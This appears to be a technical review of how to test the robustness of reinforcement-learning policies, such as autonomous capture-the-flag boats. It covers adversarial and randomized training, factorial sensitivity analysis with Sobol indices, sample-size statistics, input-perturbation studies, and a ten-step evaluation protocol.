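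These results show that training against an adversary can make a policy more robust to that adversary's disturbances but less robust to others. The changes all affect the image and leave the dynamics intact, so the results are not evidence that RARL fails under changed mass or friction.

Li and colleagues found a similar separation in a much larger study. Across 82,620 experiments, they tested policies for robot hands, groups of drones, traffic lights and power grids under thirteen kinds of uncertainty. Six affected observations, six affected actions and one changed the physical environment. A policy that withstood noise in every agent's actions could still fail when noise affected a single agent's observations. Policies that performed well in normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances better, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances grew.

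The study shows that robustness to one problem poorly predicts robustness to another. But its agents were cooperative and trained without any disturbances, so it does not show that adversarial training causes the mismatch. Competitive agents may behave differently, since their opponents already expose them to some variety.

Li and colleagues also found that ordinary training settings, such as learning rates and when to stop, could greatly affect robustness. A better combination raised robustness by an average of 35% without any adversary. With the same settings, methods designed for robustness improved by 66%. Crediting an adversary with an improvement therefore requires comparing the agent trained against it with one whose settings were tuned as carefully.

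### Random changes instead of an adversary

Domain randomization varies the simulator's parameters during training without a second learner to choose them. If $\phi$ stands for parameters such as mass and friction, and the designer draws them from a distribution $p$, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\phi)\big]$$

Training with random variation optimises average performance over the chosen conditions, whereas RARL optimises for the worst case. An adversary may find a harmful combination of conditions sooner, but random variation avoids the instability of training two competing learners. The designer still has to decide how much variation to include.

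In *Mixed-Reality Digital Twins*, Samak, Samak and Krovi (2024) tested this choice by racing two small cars against each other. Both cars learned at the same time, with help from five recorded laps by a human driver. The researchers gave copies of each car different centres of mass and different suspension and tyre stiffness, and added noise to their sensors and controls. They compared no randomization with a low level and with a high level that doubled the range of each physical parameter.

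For the real tests, they put one car on an open floor and connected it to a simulation that supplied the track and the opponent. They then compared results such as win rates and rewards between simulation and reality, and made the same comparison for a cooperative task in which four cars crossed an intersection.

| Randomization | Gap between simulation and reality, racing | Win rate of each racing car | Gap, intersection |
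|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.88% | About 30–45% | 9.38% |
| Low | 2.88% | About 35–47% | 4.12% |
| High | 8.98% | Under 25% | 33.85% |

A little variation more than halved the gap in both tasks, but twice as much made the gap larger than it was with none and also hurt performance. Each racing car won less than a quarter of the time, so about half of the races or more presumably had no winner, probably because of collisions.

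The small improvement in win rates under low randomization is much less certain. Each condition had only 16 runs in simulation and 16 in reality, so one race changes a win rate by about six percentage points. The cars seem to have raced against opponents with the same training, so the win rates do not show which policy would beat the others. A virtual opponent can't bump into a real car, so the experiment tests the effect of real tyres and motors more thoroughly than the effect of a real rival.

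Another test shows that the protection can be narrow. At the intersection, the low level had included small variations in surface friction, and the success rate was as high as 80%. On a turf mat, the success rate fell below 50%. Additional training on the turf raised it to about 75%.

### Choosing the map and the opponent together

Random variation doesn't target an agent's weaknesses, and an adversary that only minimises the agent's reward may choose impossible tasks. If it places the flag behind a solid wall, every policy scores zero and the agent learns nothing. *MAESTRO* (2023), a training method for two-player zero-sum games, avoids this by choosing tasks with high regret, the measure that guided the search for TiZero's failures in football. The map with the solid wall has zero regret because no other policy could do better than the agent, so the method doesn't favour it.

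MAESTRO selects the map and the opponent as a pair. Suppose that a blue boat has the following regrets in capture the flag:

| Defender | Open map | Walled map | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chases intruders | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Circles its flag | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.55 | |

The chasing defender is the harder opponent on average, and the walled map is the harder map. Choosing the opponent and map separately therefore pairs these two, with a regret of 0.6. But the boat has the most to learn from the chasing defender on the open map, where the regret is 0.9.

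*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes how MAESTRO finds pairs of opponents and maps on which the learner has high regret. MAESTRO keeps a population of opponents and a separate store of maps for each one. When it generates a new map, it estimates the learner's regret against a particular opponent and adds the map to that opponent's store if the regret is high. The learner then trains repeatedly on the stored pairs. As the learner improved, the selected maps had more walls in a simulated game of laser tag, and the selected tracks had more sharp turns in a car-racing game.

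MAESTRO did better than several strong alternatives in these two games. The tests included human-designed laser-tag maps and Formula 1 tracks, all new to the learner. The method also guarantees that the learner's largest regret is as small as possible, but, as with RARL, only if training reaches a Nash equilibrium of the training game, and only for the maps that the generator can create and the opponents that training can provide. The experiments varied layouts and opponents, so they do not show what would happen if the cars became heavier.

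### What could training produce, and what did it cost?

The findings conflict less when we consider whether the training could have produced the change used in the test. Adversaries that alter a runner's commands can partly imitate extra weight or weaker legs, and some agents trained against them coped better with changed mass and friction. Adversaries limited to small changes in each pixel cannot make the screen much brighter. The cars had trained on surfaces with slightly different friction, but the turf's friction was apparently outside that range.

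The drones are harder to fit into this scheme because a rival cannot imitate an error in the simulated aerodynamics. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect a connection with adversary-directed randomization but leave it for later work. A rival may force the drone off its usual path, so that it practises recovering from many more positions. That practice would help when real air pushes the drone off course, but would not necessarily prepare it for a rival that flies erratically. The sparse reward may also have encouraged flying that transfers more easily, regardless of the rival.

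The loss in ordinary performance varied just as much. Casper and colleagues found almost no loss in their final version, but high randomization made both racing cars win less often. The robot runner lost more often to its normal opponent after training against an attacker, and capture-the-flag agents trained on 10,000 maps were weaker on the shared map than those trained on 100.

Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how often conditions change. Suppose an ordinary policy wins 80% of its matches in calm water and 40% in a strong current, while a robust policy wins 75% and 60%. The robust policy wins more often overall only if a strong current occurs in more than a fifth of matches, because at one fifth its gain of 20 percentage points in the current exactly offsets its loss of 5 in calm water ($0.2\times20=0.8\times5$).

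A boat in Aquaticus may face a crosswind and an unfamiliar defender in the same match. Training against varied red teams gives it practice with defenders, and an adversary that pushes the hull could add practice with the wind. Training with both at once would also expose it to combinations, such as a defender attacking just as a gust drives the boat towards the boundary. MAESTRO's method of selecting opponents and maps in pairs could be adapted to choose these combinations, with wind conditions in place of maps.

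## What can a sensitivity analysis show about reliability?

A sensitivity analysis systematically studies how an outcome, such as win rate, varies with chosen inputs. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues) distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. For a capture-the-flag policy, an uncertainty analysis would estimate how widely the win rate varies over the conditions the boats may meet. A sensitivity analysis would trace that variation to the wind, the opponents' speed or some other input. A well-designed sensitivity analysis can also reveal the effects of combined inputs. For example, a boat that copes with a crosswind and with an unfamiliar defender separately may still lose when it meets both in one match.

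### Changing one factor at a time

In a one-at-a-time sweep, the experimenter changes one factor, records the result and returns to the baseline before changing another. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) sweeps one factor for a simulated walking robot. At each step, the researchers replaced the trained policy's action with a random one with probability $p$. As they gradually raised $p$, the performance of ten trained policies declined smoothly.

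Such a sweep works well for a factor whose effect doesn't depend on other factors. But suppose blue wins 40% of its matches when the enemies are both fast and strong, and 80% otherwise.

| | Normal strength | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fast | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The experimenter starts with normal enemies, makes them fast and sees no effect, then makes them strong instead and again sees no effect. The experimenter never tests enemies that are both fast and strong (the bottom right cell). Had the experimenter started from that cell and changed one factor at a time, they would have found that each factor changes the win rate by 40 points.

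*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes one-at-a-time testing as the most popular practice and offers a geometric proof of its inefficiency. With ten factors, according to Saltelli (2016), it leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. To reproduce this figure, scale every factor to run from −1 to 1, with the baseline at 0. The combinations then fill a ten-dimensional cube, while all the tested points lie inside a ball of radius 1, which occupies a share of

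$$\frac{\pi^{5}/5!}{2^{10}}\approx 0.0025$$

With two factors, the ball covers 79% of the square. Even these shares overstate the sweep's coverage, because it tests only points along the axes. But the untested volume matters only if the factors interact. If each factor has the same effect at every setting of the others, the experimenter can add up the separate effects without losing information.

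### Testing combinations

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen settings. In the example, this gives four conditions, including the bad one, in which enemies are both fast and strong. Averaged over both enemy strengths, the win rate falls from 0.8 to 0.6 when enemies are fast. Speed has no effect on the win rate against normal enemies but lowers it by 0.4 against strong ones, and this difference is the interaction.

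*S2Act* (2026), a study of energy-efficient neural networks, tests agents in two capture-the-flag settings. In the first, one blue agent plays against one red agent that moves at random. In the second, each side has two agents, and the red ones patrol near the border. These settings give the researchers the easy and hard tasks they wanted, but cannot show whether team size or patrolling made the second task harder. That would also require testing one against one with a patrolling enemy, and two against two with enemies that move at random.

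Factorial designs also use matches efficiently. Suppose an experiment has five factors with two settings each, which makes 32 conditions, and a budget of 3,200 matches. To estimate the effect of one factor, the experimenter compares the 1,600 matches at one setting with the 1,600 at the other. Near a 50% win rate, the 95% margin of error for that difference is about 3.5 points. A one-at-a-time sweep would divide the same budget among six conditions, with about 533 matches each, for a margin of about 6 points.

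The cost rises quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with two settings need 1,024 conditions, and with three settings they need 59,049. Experimenters therefore often run only a fraction of the combinations, which can attribute an effect to the wrong factor. Add wind to the example and suppose that it makes no difference. An experimenter who has time for four of the eight conditions might choose these:

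| Speed | Strength | Wind | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Strong | Yes | 0.4 |
| Fast | Normal | No | 0.8 |
| Normal | Strong | No | 0.8 |
| Normal | Normal | Yes | 0.8 |

In these four conditions, the effect of wind can't be distinguished from the interaction between speed and strength, even though each setting appears twice. Blue averages 0.6 with wind and 0.8 without it, but this 20-point difference could come from the wind, the interaction, or both.

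### Dividing up the variance

Sobol indices summarise such results by dividing the variance of the outcome among the factors. Let $Y$ be the win rate in a condition, $X_i$ the setting of factor $i$ and $X_{\sim i}$ the settings of all the others. If the factors vary independently, the first-order index and the total index are

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}\qquad T_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

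The first-order index is the share of the variance that factor $i$ explains by itself. The total index adds the share from every interaction that involves the factor. A factor with a total index of zero has no effect anywhere in the tested range, apart from combinations with zero probability.

In the example, let fast enemies appear half the time and strong enemies half the time, independently. The average win rate is 0.7, and the variance is

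$$0.75\,(0.8-0.7)^2+0.25\,(0.4-0.7)^2=0.03$$

Blue's win rate averages 0.6 against fast enemies and 0.8 against the rest. These two averages have a variance of 0.01, and the total variance is 0.03, so the first-order index of speed is 0.01/0.03, or 1/3. The total index of speed measures how much the win rate varies with speed when strength is fixed. Against enemies of normal strength, the win rate doesn't change, so the variance is 0. Against strong enemies, it drops from 0.8 to 0.4 when they are also fast, which gives a variance of 0.04. These two variances average 0.02, so the total index is 0.02/0.03, or 2/3. Strength has the same indices by symmetry. Each factor alone therefore accounts for a third of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third.

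The indices depend on how often each setting occurs. If fast and strong enemies each appear only 10% of the time, each factor's first-order index falls to 1/11 and its total index rises to 10/11. Most of the variance now comes from the combination of speed and strength, even though the policy is the same. The variance also shrinks from 0.03 to about 0.0016, which the indices do not show because they are shares of the variance.

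The speed and strength tests by Van Stralen and colleagues form a complete factorial design with three speeds and three strengths, if we count the unchanged game as a drop of zero. If we treat the nine conditions as equally likely, the variance in the immediate drop divides as follows.

| Source of variance | Plain network | Hierarchical agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed by itself | 50% | 34% |
| Strength by itself | 37% | 13% |
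| Interaction | 13% | 53% |

The hierarchical agent resembles the invented example. Its win rate fell by 7.8 points against faster enemies and did not fall against stronger ones. Adding the two effects predicts a loss of about 7.5 points against enemies that were both faster and stronger, but the actual loss was 25.5. The percentages are rough because each condition has only four runs, and any chance variation between conditions counts towards the interaction. They also describe changes in win rate, which partly reflect the game becoming harder.

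Deep reinforcement learning research has so far made limited use of these indices, and has not always applied them to the environment. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, applies a Sobol analysis to two settings of its own tool for measuring which parts of an image an agent relies on.

With many factors, analysts usually estimate the indices from random samples. One common formula for the total index compares the win rate $Y$ in a random condition with the win rate $Y'$ after redrawing only factor $i$:

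$$T_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-Y')^2\big]}{2\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

The formula fails badly if $Y$ is the result of a single match. In the example, individual results have a variance of 0.21, of which 0.03 comes from the conditions and 0.18 from luck. A factor that has no effect, such as the colour of the boats, would still get a total index of 0.18/0.21, or 86%, because two matches often end differently by chance. Averaging 100 matches per condition would reduce its index to about 6%.

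### Luck in the match and luck in training

Suppose that a policy's true win rate is $p$ and it plays $n$ independent matches. The standard error of the observed win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an agent wins about half of 100 matches, the standard error of its win rate is 5 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. When an experimenter compares two conditions with 100 matches each, the margin on the difference is about 14 points. Reducing the margin for a single condition to 3 points takes about 1,070 matches.

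Playing more matches cannot remove the variation between training runs. Two runs with the same code can produce policies of very different strength because they start from different random numbers. In *Territory Paint Wars*, for example, ten agents trained in the same way had win rates against a random player that differed by up to 38 percentage points. In continuous control, *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* reports that the error from testing on a limited number of episodes was small compared with the variation between runs.

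For $m$ training runs with $n$ matches each, the variance of the average win rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{p(1-p)}{mn}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true win rates of different runs. The table assumes an average win rate of 50% and a $\sigma$ of 10 points.

| Training runs | Matches per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 points |
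| 10 | 10 | 6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 points |

For claims about a training method, spreading 100 matches over ten policies nearly halves the error compared with playing them all with one policy, while playing 10,000 matches with one policy barely reduces it. A team that has already chosen the policy for its boats only needs to know how that policy plays, so 10,000 matches with it are much more useful than ten matches with each of ten policies.

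### 300 matches without a failure

If a policy fails in a share $q$ of matches, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent matches without failing is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $q$ gives

$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 matches without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 matches without a failure.

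The limit applies only to the distribution from which the experimenter drew the matches. Suppose a policy fails whenever there is a strong crosswind, and 1% of the test matches have one. The policy has a 5% chance of passing all 300 matches. If it is then used on a coast where 30% of days have a strong crosswind, it will fail in about 30% of its matches there. If the simulator has no wind at all, even a million matches will provide no evidence about how the policy handles crosswinds.

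The matches also have to be independent. If the policy and the scripted opponent are both deterministic and always start from the same position, all 300 matches will be identical. If the developers correct every failure and then rerun the same 300 matches, they have fitted the policy to those matches and need new ones for the final estimate.

An intelligent opponent also doesn't draw its tactics from the experimenter's distribution. Gleave and colleagues showed that an attacker trained against one frozen agent can reliably cause failures that are rare against ordinary opponents.

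### Sensitivity inside the network

Developers with access to the network can also measure how its choices respond to small changes in its inputs. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) turned the pixels of Atari images black one at a time. When this changed the agent's choice of action, Korkmaz recorded how much lower the network rated the new action than the original one on the unaltered image. In RoadRunner, an agent trained without adversarial training was sensitive to a part of the screen it could never enter. Adversarial training removed some sensitivities and created others. Testing pixels one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. The recorded differences also depend on the network's own ratings, which may be wrong.

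A later method changes all the pixels together. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, calls a vector $v$ a high-sensitivity direction if a small shift of the input along $v$ greatly reduces the agent's expected return, while an equal shift in a random direction has almost no effect. Korkmaz found candidates by computing a very small change that would alter the agent's action in one randomly chosen image, then added a shift in that direction to every image of another episode. The table gives the damage from 0 (no loss) to 1 (total collapse), averaged over ten episodes.

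| Game | Random direction | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A simplified policy shows why random noise has a much weaker effect than a shift chosen to change the agent's action. Suppose the agent gives each action $a$ a score $w_a\cdot s$, where $s$ is the list of pixel values and $w_a$ is a list of weights, and takes the action with the highest score. Shifting $s$ along $w_b$ raises the score of action $b$ more than any other shift of the same length. A random shift of that length is mostly in directions that don't affect the score, so its effect is typically smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixels. For an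 image of 84 by 84 pixels, that factor is 84. An agent can therefore pass a test with random sensor noise even if a much smaller shift in the right direction would ruin its performance.

Directions that Korkmaz computed from ordinary agents also damaged agents trained to resist altered observations, by 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong. Directions computed another way caused damage of only 0.12 in BankHeist and 0.02 in JamesBond. Because the result depends so much on the method, a search that finds no harmful direction is weak evidence that none exists.

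Changing an agent's actions also doesn't necessarily harm it much. In JamesBond, computing a new direction for every image caused damage of 0.10, compared with 0.61 for a single fixed direction. The new directions produced various wrong actions, while the fixed one kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

The gradient of a policy has the same limitation. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the gradient of

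$$-\log \pi\big(a^*(s)\mid s'\big)$$

with respect to $s'$, evaluated at $s'=s$, where $a^*(s)$ is the agent's preferred action in state $s$. It gives the direction in which a small change of input moves the policy away from that action fastest. It contains no information about whether the alternative would be worse.

For a boat that chooses between attacking and guarding, the size of this gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the preferred action. All else being equal, the gradient is 400 times as large when $p$ is 0.6 as when $p$ is 0.999. But a boat with $p$ at 0.6 may be in a position where both actions are equally good, so switching does no harm. A boat with $p$ at 0.999 may be heading straight for a defender, and a slightly larger sensor error could still reverse its choice.

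These measurements need a control as well. Korkmaz combined the gradients from many images into one dominant direction and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the direction from one set of images fits another set. For Pong, the score was only 0.49 when both sets were unaltered, and 0.04 when an adversary had altered one of them. Without the 0.49 score, a reader would attribute the whole difference between 1 and 0.04 to the adversary.

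### Learning error and reward during a cyberattack

Internal signals can also change sharply while performance stays almost the same. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, studied an attacker in a simulated network of 12 machines. This is capture the flag in the computer-security sense, in which a single attacker tries to take control of valuable machines. The attacker learned by estimating the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Its learning error after a step is

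$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

which is the difference between the value suggested by what just happened and the earlier estimate.

Twice during training, the researchers disabled the attack method that the agent had come to prefer. Each time, the learning error rose six- to eightfold and soon fell back. Reward dipped briefly at each change but otherwise stayed close to that of an agent in an unchanged network, which levelled off at about 470. With another defence, which had a 30% chance of restoring each captured machine, the learning error stayed high and reward fell to about 60–70% of the normal level. A large rise in learning error could therefore occur with only a small or temporary loss of reward, but the loss was serious when the rise persisted.

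Goel and colleagues studied the agent during training. When its preferred method was disabled, it could update its estimates and switch to another. A frozen policy might have kept trying the disabled method. The stable reward is therefore evidence that the agent recovered quickly by learning, but it does not show how a policy would perform without retraining.

In a larger network of 500 machines, the same researchers followed an agent trained with PPO. Between episodes 19 and 25, its policy became almost deterministic while reward was still improving. Reward then fell, and from episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the agent preferred the same action. Goel and colleagues conclude that the policy's collapse caused the collapse in reward. The order of events fits this explanation, but an earlier faulty update could have caused both. Repeating the training while forcing the agent to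 keep trying varied actions would test the explanation better.

### What the results can support

A well-designed sensitivity analysis can rank the factors it includes, but the ranking applies only to the ranges tested, because a factor varied by 5% will usually seem less important than one varied by 50%. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which measures how strongly learning algorithms depend on their settings, restricts its claims to the simulated-robot environments it tested. The researchers also recalculated their measure five times, leaving out a different environment each time. Someone ranking threats to a capture-the-flag policy could similarly leave out one map or opponent at a time to check whether any single one determines the order.

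Sweeps with small steps can also locate thresholds. If blue wins about 78% of its matches in currents up to 0.4 metres per second and 45% at 0.5, the policy starts to fail between those speeds. That threshold may shift when another factor changes, so a report of the sweep has to include the opponents and weather used.

A comparison of two policies is more precise when both face the same starting positions, opponents and random events. Suppose each policy plays the same 100 matches and the results differ in 20 of them, with policy A winning 15 of those and policy B winning 5. A's win rate is then 10 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points. If the policies had played separate sets of 100 matches, with win rates near 50%, the margin would have been about 14 points, and the same difference could easily have been luck.

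A comparison can measure consistency as well as average performance. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) compares two versions of PPO on generated control problems for which the best possible result is known, using 80 problems for each version. The versions differed only in the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the network. The variance of the distance from the best result was 2.6 times as large with one optimizer as with the other. With that many problems, a ratio that large would be very unlikely if the two were equally consistent. Capture the flag has no known best result, so the same comparison would have to use win rates against fixed opponents.

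None of this extends to conditions outside the tested range. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) describes a method that does make predictions for new environments, but only nearby ones. If $\theta^*(\phi)$ stands for the best network parameters when the environment has parameter $\phi$, the prediction is

$$\theta^*(\phi+\Delta)\approx\theta^*(\phi)+\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\,\Delta$$

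A sensitivity analysis based on a derivative extrapolates in a straight line from one point, so it fails where the best policy changes abruptly. In the earlier example of two tags against one captured flag, the best policy switches at a tag reward of 75. The derivative at 76 is therefore zero, even though the boat should attack at 74.

Finding the cause of a failure requires an intervention. Suppose a boat loses most often on windy days. The wind may push it off course, or its opponents may attack more on those days. An experimenter can set the wind in a simulator independently of everything else, so a factorial design establishes that the wind lowers the win rate in the simulator, but not how, because the wind affects the boat's path, its observations and its opponents.

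Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, describe a way to test whether one error in an agent's observation changes the outcome of an episode. They alter a single entry in the observation at a single step of a strategy game. If the agent then chooses a sufficiently different action, they simulate the rest of the episode and compare its outcome with that of the unaltered episode. Both episodes have the same true state when the entry is altered, so a consistent difference over repeated simulations must come from the alteration. The false observation must be one that could occur in the game, which rules out many of the changes that following a gradient would produce. The method takes a lot of computation, because every alteration needs its own simulation to the end of the episode, and it misses failures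 that need several errors in a row.

### A protocol for a capture-the-flag policy

The simulator settings in *SPLASH!* can serve as a baseline: two boats per team, a 160 by 80 metre field, a 10-metre tagging radius, a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and a 30-second wait between tags. The alternatives below are illustrative, and anyone running the analysis would replace them with values measured at their own site.

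| Factor | Baseline | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' top speed | 1.5 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| Wait between opponents' tags | 30 s | 15 s |
| Current across the field | None | 0.3 m/s |
| Delay in observations | None | 0.5 s |
| Opponents | From the same training run | From a separate training run |

At top speed, a boat takes about 53 seconds to travel half the length of the field. In that time, the alternative current would push it 16 metres sideways if it did not correct its course.

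1. Before testing, write down how often each condition is likely to occur in use, which loss of win rate would matter (10 points, for example) and which events count as severe failures, such as leaving the field or colliding.
2. Train five policies with different random seeds, stop each by a rule chosen in advance, and freeze them.
3. Play 100 matches with each policy in all 32 combinations of the five factors, 16,000 matches in total. Use the same starting positions and random seeds for every policy. Record grabs, captures, tags and severe failures as well as wins.
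4. Calculate first-order and total indices for each policy, with the conditions weighted by how often they should occur. Also list the worst combinations separately, because a rare disaster adds little to the variance. Repeat the worst ones with new seeds, since the lowest of 32 noisy results is probably too low.
5. Sweep the factors with the highest total indices in small steps, with the other factors at their most harmful settings. Play 400 matches per step, for a margin of error of about 5 points.
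6. Retrain a copy of each policy in the worst conditions, to estimate how much of the loss comes from a harder game.
7. Train an attacker against each frozen policy, starting from normal positions, and report how many matches it needed to find a weakness. If it finds none, report the number of matches it played.
8. Replay the failed matches from shortly before the failure. Change one thing in each replay, such as the current or one entry in the observation, and repeat the replay enough times to rule out luck.
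9. Choose the policy for the boats. Draw 300 new matches from the distribution written down in step 1. If there are no severe failures, report that their rate is below about 1% for that distribution and those opponents.
10. Play the same pairings in the simulator and on the water, and log wind and current. Twenty games on the water leave a margin of about 22 points either way near a 50% win rate, enough to detect a collapse but not the 10-point loss defined in step 1.
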